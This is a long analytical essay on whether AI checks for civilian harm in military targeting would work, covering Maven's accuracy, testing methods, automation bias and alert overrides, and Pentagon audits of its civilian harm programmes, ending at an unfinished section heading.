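Nobody outside the military knows the base rate, and it surely varies. It is probably higher among entries that nobody has checked for ten years than among targets that analysts vetted last week, so the same software could be worth running on the first group and nearly useless on the second.

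With the original threshold instead of the strict one, analysts find three more civilian sites for about 21 more hours of work. If the threshold is loosened again, they find, on average, half a site more for another 75 hours. That may be worth it if the site is a full school and the strike can wait, but not if analysts could use the time to re-examine the oldest records. No single level of accuracy is enough for every campaign. A hard stop needs a lower false alarm rate than a soft alert, because each of its false alarms holds up a lawful strike. These figures assume that analysts keep spending half an hour on every alert even when most turn out to be wrong.

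A single accuracy figure can be badly misleading. The check in the original example is correct for 95 percent of the 1,000 targets, but software that never raised an alert would be correct for 99 percent and miss every school.

### Published accuracy figures

Most publicly available figures on military image recognition come from Maven and measure how well software recognises objects such as people and vehicles. A civilian-harm check often requires a harder judgement, such as whether a building is still a barracks.

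Early reports of Maven's accuracy conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80 percent a week after combat trials began in 2017. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that the first detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that one problem was that the software assessed each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using it. A detector that is right on 80 percent of frames could still flicker constantly, so the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to.

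Bloomberg published the best-known comparison in 2024, using Pentagon data that showed Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Air Force Times reports that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures describe an older system and don't include a false alarm rate, which is needed to work out how many alerts would be correct.

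*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review, summarises newer figures from Manson's book. Models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan managed only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against the jungle than they had against dusty ground. Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after the US military began using it in Ukraine. At that rate, checking the area within 300 metres of a target (about 0.28 square kilometres) would produce nearly three false detections. The Ukrainian figure probably refers mainly to military equipment, and software trained to find civilians could do better or worse.

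The book also gives an example that favours the software. Just before a drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When the Maven team ran its software on the same video, the software detected him in less than a second. A warning that much earlier could give a crew time to hold fire when someone arrives late.

No overall accuracy figure for the current system appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, says it has improved its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* doesn't give the numbers behind this claim. The models may have overtaken analysts since 2024 or match them only on certain objects in clear weather.

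NGA has also started to accredit image models. Its director said the pilot programme would recognise high-quality AI and identify areas for improvement (DefenseScoop, 2024). The agency then set formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk. By May 2026 it was inviting companies to a 90-day validation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Accreditation could help a commander choose a model, but outsiders can't judge the standard without the scores. They have few other sources of information because the Pentagon has for years exempted Maven from freedom of information requests, Kraus notes. The military mostly publicises speed and staffing. CSIS cites an assessment that the 20-person cell matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000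 people.

### Why testing is difficult

Confirmed errors are rare, which makes sensitivity hard to measure. If a test includes 10 civilian sites and the check finds 9, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. If it finds 90 out of 100, the interval is about 82 to 95 percent. But if only 1 percent of targets are civilian sites, testers would need about 10,000 targets to get 100 such sites, and someone would have to establish what each target really was.

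A test result from one place may not hold in another. Maven's models struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, and on unmanned boats a splash of sea water on the lens could make the software lose a ship. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing that relatively small changes in a statistical AI's inputs can substantially change its outputs (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Testers therefore can't assume that a check that works on two similar streets will work on the one between them. Updates can also make a test result out of date. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that a developer's advertised success rate can be deceptive because some systems keep changing as they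 take in new data.

The software's confidence scores can't replace a test. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time when its confidence score was 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the results, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. If a check's scores are that unreliable, moving the threshold won't produce the trade-off in the table.

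Adversaries also adapt. Viveros Álvarez warns of inputs designed to make software classify civilian infrastructure as military. A defender has more reason to make a depot look like a clinic, which would raise the false alarm rate. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. A test on old satellite images would include few attempts to fool the check by enemies who knew how it worked.

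Even after a strike, testers may not learn whether the target was civilian. *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas* (Morais Figueiredo and Lewis, 2025), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes civilians as a potential "blind spot" because militaries usually concentrate on effects on the enemy and their own forces. Suppose forces struck all 1,000 targets in the original example, and reviewers later recognised only 4 of the 10 civilian sites, all among the 9 the check had flagged. The check would seem to have caught every mistake, while its other 5 correct alerts would count as false alarms.

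When an alert stops a strike, it is harder to test whether the alert was correct, because there is no bomb damage to investigate and what was in the building may never be confirmed.

### Four feasible tests

Testers can replay past incidents, giving the software only the information that was available before the strike. The shepherd video was a small test of this kind. Kraus quotes a Maven team member's claim that the ten Afghans killed in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if the military had applied AI to its drone feeds sooner. The military could test this claim by running current software on the original footage, at its original resolution, to see what it detects and when.

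A fair replay must also include many ordinary strikes, because the false alarm rate can't be measured from incidents alone. Testers would also have to exclude information that emerged after each strike. If a language model was trained after February 2026, its training data probably includes reports that an American missile hit a school in Minab, so it could flag the site from memory. An older model, using a copy of the databases as they stood before the strike, would give a more reliable result.

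In an exercise, testers can plant as many errors as they like. They could relabel 50 schools and clinics as barracks in a list of 1,000 targets, then give the software to only some of the teams. Comparing the teams would show how many errors people catch with the software's help, which matters more than how many it flags by itself. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis recommend war games and red-teaming for training in civilian harm mitigation. A red team could also try to deceive the software with camouflage or false websites. The army has already used exercises to measure Maven's speed.

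The realism of planted errors depends on the people who invent them. Participants may also look harder if they expect mistakes. With 50 errors on the list, about half the alerts would be right, as in the table. Officers could then trust the alerts too much in a real campaign where errors are rarer and a smaller share of alerts would be right.

A silent trial avoids that distortion. The software runs on real target lists alongside current practice and records its alerts, but planners don't see them. Analysts then review the alerts, which gives a realistic count of false alarms and of the hours needed to check them. Misses are harder to count because analysts would have to check the targets that had no alert. In the original example, about 940 targets have no alert and one of them is a civilian site, so a random sample of 100 has about an 11 percent chance of including it.

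Withholding alerts during a war would also be hard to defend if the software had flagged a school that the planners then struck. Testers could instead run the trial on peacetime target databases, or have a reviewer read the alerts and forward serious ones to the planners. Forwarding alerts would change some of the outcomes under study, but that is a minor drawback.

Finally, testers can compare the check's output with casualty records that the military didn't create. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine have a five-person unit that records casualties, including a munitions expert, and use standard forms on site visits. Airwars had recorded more than 12,300 incidents in 11 conflicts by August 2025. It sorts them into six categories by the consistency and quality of the sources, from "confirmed" to "no civilian harm reported". If a well-documented incident matches a strike that triggered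 no alert, the check may have missed something.

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) has already used casualty data from Somalia to examine Maven's early record. Such data can't show that an alert was false, because monitors who rely heavily on local media and social networks will not hear of every death. Monitors also need the military's help to match incidents with strikes, since the exact times and coordinates of strikes are usually secret.

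### The data a military would need

All this depends on what a military records. For each incident, Morais Figueiredo and Lewis suggest recording the weapon and munition, the type of target, whether the strike was deliberate or dynamic, the location and characteristics of damaged infrastructure, and the civilian harm that planners expected. With the last item, a military could compare its forecasts with the results, which Garlasco said he had never seen the Pentagon do.

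Recording these items together can reveal causes that a death toll alone would not show. A Ukrainian military team that tracked civilian casualties found that certain mortars caused a disproportionate number of them. This was partly because lower-ranking officers could approve the use of these mortars, so the armed forces moved the decision to a higher level.

To test an AI check, a military would have to record, in addition to the items on UNIDIR's list, the software version, the data available to the software at the time, the score, any alert, and what the reviewer decided and why. It would also need these records for strikes with no reported harm, because it couldn't calculate a false alarm rate without them. Chapa told Congress that it can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards how a complex system reached a recommendation, which is a reason to save the inputs when the software runs.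 Manson says outsiders would also need to know how long the military spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to vet each target.

Collecting enough data takes time. The international force in Afghanistan, which arrived in 2001, had enough to analyse trends by 2009. The United States would now start from a weaker position because its planned database of civilian harm has lost its funding.

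## Do people act on the alerts they receive?

The most extensive evidence on how people respond to software warnings comes from medicine. When a doctor orders a drug that may react badly with another, or that the patient is allergic to, the prescribing software shows an alert. Doctors can override most of these alerts. Researchers count how often they do, and some check patients' records to see whether the overrides were reasonable.

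### Override rates in medicine

In 2006 van der Sijs and colleagues reported that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug-safety alerts, a range that *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* still cites. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46 to 96 percent.

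Two newer reviews pool results for drug interaction alerts alone. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reports an average override rate of 90 percent across 16 studies, even after adjustments that greatly reduced the number of alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found an average of 80 percent, with individual results from 55 to 96 percent. Hospitals differ too much for either average to predict the rate at a particular one, but override rates overall have hardly changed in twenty years.

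Many of these overrides are sensible, because many of the alerts are irrelevant to the patient. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists and doctors judged each override against guidelines and the patient's chart. The share they judged appropriate varies widely, even for the same type of alert.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
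| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risks for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Part of this variation probably comes from the reviewers' criteria. Doctors' most common explanation for an override is "will monitor", which takes one click and doesn't show whether anyone monitored the patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may also dismiss an alert and then act on it, for example by ordering a heart test. A military that recorded only clicks also couldn't tell whether a planner who dismissed a warning about a clinic had ignored it or phoned someone to check.

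Only five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients. All five reported more adverse drug effects.

### Why doctors override alerts

The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant alerts stop paying attention to any of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms get doctors into the habit of overriding alerts, which then causes them to miss real dangers. At one large health system, alerts interrupted hospital staff 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of their time, or just under five seconds per alert, according to *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. At this pace, a targeting cell would get through the 59 alerts in the earlier example of 1,000 targets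 in about five minutes, instead of the 29 hours a proper review would take.

Fatigue may not fully explain why people dismiss alerts. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They argue that tired users would override every type of alert at a similar rate. If users mostly dismiss one type, they may misjudge its importance, or the alert may be poorly explained on screen. Cutting the number of alerts could then remove useful ones without solving the problem. To detect fatigue, they recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A targeting headquarters could do this only if it began keeping records when it introduced the check.

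People may also dismiss an alert about a risk that has been taken before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Staff accepted 63 percent of the 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 60 and 66 percent from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing fatigue. But they accepted only 40 percent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, compared with 96 percent when the patient had not. Presumably they reasoned that a patient who had come to no harm so far would be fine again. A planner could easily reason the same way about a target that several earlier reviews had approved.

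### Fewer alerts, ranked alerts and hard stops

Showing only relevant alerts can help. In a Dutch trial, intensive care units switched to software that warned only about drug combinations that are dangerous for intensive care patients. Staff then gave 12 percent fewer high-risk combinations per drug administered, according to *Computerised Decision Support Alerts for High-Risk Drug Combinations*. The improvement is modest, but the trial measured the drugs patients received rather than how doctors responded to the alerts on screen.

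Ranking alerts by severity appears to have a much larger effect, though the best-known comparison does not isolate it. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a 2009 study of two hospitals that used the same database of drug interactions. One ranked its alerts and blocked any order that triggered one of the most serious. The other neither ranked its alerts nor interrupted doctors with them, and its doctors accepted only 34 percent of the same serious alerts. Doctors at the first hospital complied because the system blocked the order, so the comparison can't show how they would have responded to ranking alone. Such a strict rule was practical because these alerts made up only 0.2 percent of the total.

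The clearest evidence on hard stops comes from a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, which Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. The trial tested an alert that blocked orders for warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients who take both. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to the alert or to standard practice, in which pharmacists telephoned doctors who ordered the two drugs together. To get past the alert, clinicians had to call the pharmacy or state that they were prescribing the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

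Clinicians dropped the order after 57 percent of blocking alerts, compared with 13.5 percent of equivalent cases under standard practice. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but a difference remained at the end.

The trial ended early because the alert delayed needed treatment. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, a critically ill patient didn't receive it as a preventive treatment, and two others went without warfarin for one and three days. These were 4 of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the alert. None of the delays harmed the patient, according to Penn Medicine, but the hospital's ethics board considered them serious enough to stop the trial. The board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether the researchers could ethically withhold it from half the clinicians. Strom and Schinnar add that it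 is unclear whether the alert did more good than harm, because nobody had examined how many patients the drug combination injured.

A hard stop in targeting carries a similar risk. The military can usually strike a depot a day late, but if the target is a missile launcher, it may fire during the delay and kill people elsewhere. Testers would therefore have to count the lawful strikes that a hard stop delays, as well as the mistakes it prevents, and record what happened because of each delay.

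### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

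The Navy's investigation gives a somewhat different account, in which the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The correct information was on board, but the system did not interrupt anyone to warn that the target was probably an airliner. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes as one of four cases to argue that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents. Both explanations may be partly right, since a frightened crew is more likely to misread poorly displayed data. A civilian-harm check would have to put the evidence against a strike where the person deciding can't overlook it.

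The Patriot air defence system's accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq involved the opposite error. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that another aircraft narrowly escaped. There were only 11 Patriot launches, according to Breaking Defense, so 18 percent of them hit friendly aircraft.

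The Patriot could track aircraft, classify them and recommend whether to fire. The crew's job was to monitor it and step in if it was wrong. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* says people find this role difficult because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The army had also encouraged reliance on the machine. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, it sent the batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, which would require them to operate with considerable autonomy to respond in time.

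In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. He was an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, and he led the army's efforts after the shootdowns to make crews more vigilant. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. More people did not guarantee a better check either. In the F/A-18 shootdown, operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

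### Experiments with the public and with cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, used such advice. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or to an adversary, using features such as wing and tail shape. They practised five times with feedback, then identified ten more aircraft with some features hidden and seven or ten seconds for each.

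After answering, most participants received a suggestion and could change their answers, though in some rounds no suggestion came. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training.

People changed their answer after 23 percent of the suggestions. A random half of the suggestions were wrong, so about half should have contradicted the person's first answer. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched in nearly half of those cases.

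Holding other factors constant, people with a moderate background in AI switched most often, after 25 percent of the AI's suggestions. The rate was about 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about AI overestimate it, while those who know more also recognise its limits. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after more than 25 percent of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

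These results measure willingness to switch, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Kahn and colleagues measured such mistakes more directly. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They analysed the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9 percent for the public. When the analysis included only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for other differences, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, so telling users how well a check performs may affect whether they heed it.

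Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds, almost the same as the public. This would be discouraging for a civilian-harm check, but the figure is probably misleading because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as rejecting correct advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 rounds with advice. The AI should have disagreed with the cadet in only about half of those, but the analysis covers 516.

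By a rough estimate, the cadets accepted about half of the AI's valid corrections. If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, or 258, the cadets changed their answer in 29 of those. If their initial answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, about 59 of the 258 rounds began with a mistake. The real share of corrections accepted could be lower, because the time limit probably caused more initial mistakes than in practice.

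Neither experiment tested an AI that argues against a decision to strike. The closest case is when a participant calls an aircraft hostile and the adviser calls it friendly, but the main results don't separate this from the reverse. The cadets were also students taking a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, with no commander waiting for their answers.

The design also excluded errors of omission, in which people fail to notice a danger because the machine raised no alarm. This may be the more serious form of automation bias for a civilian-harm check, since a planner who gets no alert about a school may stop looking for schools. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors when software is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Making a check more accurate could therefore make people less likely to catch the dangers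 it still misses.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, traces the problem to the user, the technical design and the organisation. Training like the cadets' mainly addresses the user's part. It would not have helped much before the Minab strike, when senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings on purpose.

### Why pilots obey ground-proximity warnings

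The strongest evidence that alerts can work comes from aviation. A crew that is lost in cloud or misreads its altitude can fly a working aircraft into a mountain, an accident called controlled flight into terrain. The United States has required ground-proximity warnings on airliners since 1974. According to Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety*, the original system gave too little warning when the terrain ahead rose steeply, because its radio altimeter measured the distance to the ground directly below. An enhanced version, introduced in 1996, compares the aircraft's position and the path ahead with a database of terrain and obstacles.

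Accidents then fell sharply. Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, reported that no US-registered aircraft with the enhanced system had had such an accident. By 2008, more than 16,000 aircraft had been fitted with it, and AIN (2008) reported an accident rate of zero among all aircraft that carried it. Later figures show large reductions, but not to zero. Uniting Aviation reports that the worldwide accident rate has fallen by a factor of seven since 1998, or about 86 percent. NBAA (2026), a business aviation association, credits the technology with a 98 percent reduction among airlines over two decades.

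Some of the improvement probably came from better navigation and training, which airlines introduced over the same years. Accidents of this kind also still happen, involving 38 business aircraft and 114 deaths from 2017 to 2025 by NBAA's count. NBAA is surveying pilots about what affects whether they follow the warnings. Even so, no alert in medicine has a comparable record. But several conditions that make pilots likely to obey are weaker or missing in a targeting cell.

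**A clear required action.** A pilot who hears "pull up" is meant to climb at once, without first working out where the mountain is. SKYbrary's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Response to EGPWS* recommends clear procedures and training so that crews respond correctly. A planner who learns that a target may be a school could look for new imagery, consult the agency responsible for the database entry, choose a smaller weapon, postpone the strike or drop the target, but may do none of these if the alert says only "possible civilian site". A more useful alert would name the next step and who should take it, for example that an analyst must compare the target with imagery from the past month.

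Cockpit terrain warnings give few false alarms because mountains don't move or change their function, so an accurate map and position are enough to predict most collisions. A change in a building's use is harder to detect, and in the earlier example only 15 percent of alerts were right. A targeting check is most like a terrain warning when it compares two well-established facts, such as the coordinates of an aim point and those of a known hospital. It is less like one when it infers from a few images that a compound looks civilian. Planners who see both kinds of alert on one screen could learn to ignore the reliable ones.

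**Personal risk to the user.** A pilot who ignores a warning may die along with the passengers, whereas a planner who ignores one may kill strangers, often in another country, and never find out. Heeding a false alarm can also endanger the planner's own side, because an enemy launcher that survives may fire at friendly troops. Even a conscientious planner therefore has a reason to read an ambiguous alert as a false alarm. Doctors are in a somewhat similar position, since the patient bears the risk, but they usually know the patient and may see the consequences.

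**Little disruption from complying.** A pilot who climbs unnecessarily usually loses some fuel and a few minutes. The effect of delaying a strike depends on the target. If the target is a naval building that has stood in the same place for decades, a day's delay may matter little, unless the plan relies on surprise or on hitting many sites at once. If it is a launcher about to fire, a few minutes may be too long. Alerts are therefore better suited to fixed targets, but commanders can make even a minor delay disruptive by demanding a certain number of targets by the next morning.

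### From detection to lives saved

Suppose a company offers a check and claims that it detects 80 percent of the dangers it is designed to find. To estimate how much harm it would prevent, a military also needs to know how much harm comes from those dangers and how often planners heed a correct alert:

reduction in harm = share of harm the check addresses × share of that harm it detects × share of correct alerts that planners heed

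If 40 out of 100 civilian deaths would have causes that the check addresses, the check detects 80 percent of those, and planners heed half of the correct alerts, then the check would raise alerts for 32 deaths and planners would prevent 16, reducing harm by 16 percent. This assumes that heeding an alert always prevents the harm and that planners are equally likely to heed an alert whether it concerns many people or few.

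All the rates in the table are invented.

| Scenario | Harm addressed | Detected | Heeded | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 80% | 50% | 16% |
| Perfect detection | 40% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Planners heed few alerts | 40% | 80% | 20% | 6% |
| Planners heed nearly all alerts | 40% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Stricter threshold, more trust | 40% | 60% | 80% | 19% |
| Looser threshold, less trust | 40% | 95% | 25% | 10% |

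Perfecting the software adds only four percentage points to the original result, while persuading planners to act on nearly every correct alert almost doubles it. A looser threshold detects more but also raises more false alarms. If planners respond by dismissing more alerts, the check may save fewer lives than a stricter one would.

The medical figures don't fit the formula directly because they count irrelevant alerts along with correct ones. Doctors override about 80 percent of all interaction alerts, but they may heed a larger share of the correct ones. A military would need to measure how often people act on correct alerts, for instance by planting errors in an exercise.

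The formula also leaves out errors of omission. If planners examine targets less carefully once they have the check, they may miss dangers they would previously have caught. If those misses lead to 5 additional deaths, a check that prevents 16 deaths reduces the total by only 11.

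## What have audits found about existing civilian harm programmes?

People are needed to investigate software warnings that a target may be a school, and to find out who died in a strike. In August 2022 the US Defense Department adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP), which promised staff for this work. In May 2026 the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported that the department had not fully met any of the plan's eleven objectives by the deadline. By then most of the staff had left.

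### Audits before the plan

The DoD Inspector General (2021) examined how CENTCOM chose targets and reported civilian casualties. It found that CENTCOM had followed the prescribed procedures for choosing and striking targets. A unit can follow these procedures and still bomb a family home if the intelligence is wrong. The Inspector General also found that CENTCOM's casualty records were inconsistent. Without complete records, CENTCOM couldn't show that its units had complied with policy, and it had less information to learn from.

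Another inquiry concerned whistle-blower complaints about strikes in Syria. CENTCOM had not reported the complaints as possible violations of the law of war because its investigations found them not credible. According to BloombergQuint, the inspector general concluded that at least one complaint had been credible when made and that CENTCOM should have forwarded it.

Congress also ordered an outside assessment from the research organisation RAND, which worked with CNA. Reuters' *Study faults US military on civilian casualties* (2022) reports that RAND found "considerable weaknesses" in how the military reviewed allegations of civilian deaths. Middle East Eye reports that the task force fighting the Islamic State had assigned three people to investigate the allegations. The team's small size may help explain why the military's files from Iraq and Syria contain so few misidentifications.

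### What the plan set out to build

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* on 27 January 2022, the day RAND released its study. The plan spread 133 actions over four fiscal years, ending in September 2025.

Civilian environment teams at the combatant commands would map where people live and which buildings, networks and services they depend on, so that commanders could foresee both the immediate and later effects of a strike. Red teams would question planners' assumptions. Civilian harm assessment cells would review reports of casualties and look for patterns. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train staff and lend experts to the commands, and a common database would store reports of harm in a standard format.

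None of these people could stop a strike, so their advice worked like a soft alert that commanders could override. Wes Bryant, who led casualty assessments at the center, said the staff advised commanders but had no part in the decision or the legal review, according to *Pentagon moves to gut operations focused on reducing civilian harm*, a Washington Post story reprinted by the Daily Herald.

The plan took up 61 of the 68 recommendations in nine earlier studies. But the Government Accountability Office's audit *Civilian Harm* (2024) found that some officials did not know what would count as an improvement. The office recommended setting performance goals and measures, but the department rejected that recommendation. The inspector general could later check whether the department had carried out the plan, but there was still no agreed way to tell whether it saved lives.

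### The inspector general's evaluation

The DoD Inspector General (2026) conducted the evaluation from October 2024 to September 2025. Evaluators collected documents from the responsible commands and offices, visited the center and the Joint Special Operations Command, and met nine outside groups, including CIVIC, Airwars and Human Rights Watch. They rated each organisation's progress on each action, then combined the ratings into one per objective.

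The ratings were generous. An action counted as "mostly complete" if more than half of the organisations responsible had finished it or were on course to do so by the end of fiscal 2025. An objective got the same rating if more than half of its actions were at least mostly complete. If every action involved the same number of organisations, an objective could be "mostly complete" with just over a quarter of the work on course and none of it finished.

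Even so, the department had made progress by February 2025. It had issued a department-wide policy and updated its doctrine, including its targeting manual. Five of the ten combatant commands had drafted their own policies, and the army had reopened a school for red teams. The report's main text lists seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partly complete, but an appendix lists six and five, respectively. The table uses the appendix's figures.

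| Objective | Rating in February 2025 | Main gap or later loss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | Partly complete | No meetings after December 2024 |
| Center of Excellence | Mostly complete | Lost staff and leaders |
| Doctrine, training and exercises | Partly complete | Updates to military education unfinished |
| Knowledge of civilians in targeting | Mostly complete | Commands lacked intelligence products that used it |
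| Misidentification and bias | Partly complete | No common levels of certainty for positive identification |
| Reporting and database | Mostly complete | Database failed user tests, then lost its funding |
| Assessing and investigating harm | Mostly complete | Few commands had practised; no minimum standards |
| Responding to harm | Partly complete | Key guidance out of date |
| Work with partner militaries | Mostly complete | Reviews of partners' records unfinished |
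| Multinational operations | Partly complete | Missing from army and air force exercises |
| Dedicated staff | Mostly complete | Many reassigned; 2026 budget request dropped most funding |

By July 2025 the inspector general considered all eleven objectives at risk, because organisations responsible for them had stopped work.

Some of the delay came before the cuts. At least 14 organisations had trouble hiring and training qualified people. The steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years into the plan. It also relied on organisations to report their own progress, through a tool whose data an official in the policy office called incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had verified the commands' reports, but the evaluators couldn't confirm this because officials had denied them access to the tool.

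The database might have arrived late even with full funding. The inspector general describes it as on track for first use on 1 October 2025, but also says user testing had shown it to be unusable.

In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the army secretary each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the center. The army also wanted to scrap the plan and the department's policy on civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had approved the cuts. The army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors, and an official at one combatant command said the command had given up most of its civilian harm work by March 2025.

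### Is the department breaking the law?

Two federal laws limit how far the department can cut its civilian harm programmes. One requires a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. The other requires the department to run the center and lists its tasks. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy because it lacked many of the people and tools needed to carry out the policy. *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, a Just Security analysis by a CIVIC staff member, goes further and says the report reveals violations of both policy and law.

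The inspector general recommended that the Joint Staff work with the center to give commands sample guidance and training, for example on positive identification and countering bias. The inspector general also recommended that the policy office draw up a plan for complying with both laws, stating what staff and tools it needed and what risks it was accepting.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, answered that the department already complied because it had appointed the official and the center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a compliance plan but said reviews of the center and the policy were under way. The inspector general replied that the laws also assign work to the official and the center, and left both recommendations unresolved.

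The department's own figures partly support each side. The *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), issued under the department's new secondary name, the Department of War, says the center shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to 9 by the end of September. It calls this a cut of about two-thirds, though it is more than three-quarters. In the fiscal year ending that month, the center still trained 212 people, advised commands and built a prototype AI assistant for military staff. But it lost the database, which was supposed to serve three of its nine purposes under the law.

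Bryant, who lost his job at the center in 2025, called the inspector general's report a "whitewash". In The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026), he said the report ignored a deliberate attempt to shut down the whole programme, and that the center was now "a shell on paper" with no budget or authority. His criticism is partly unfair, because the inspector general describes the proposals to abolish the center. But the published report gives no total for the staff who left, so a reader could easily underestimate the loss.

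### Staff cuts and the case for them

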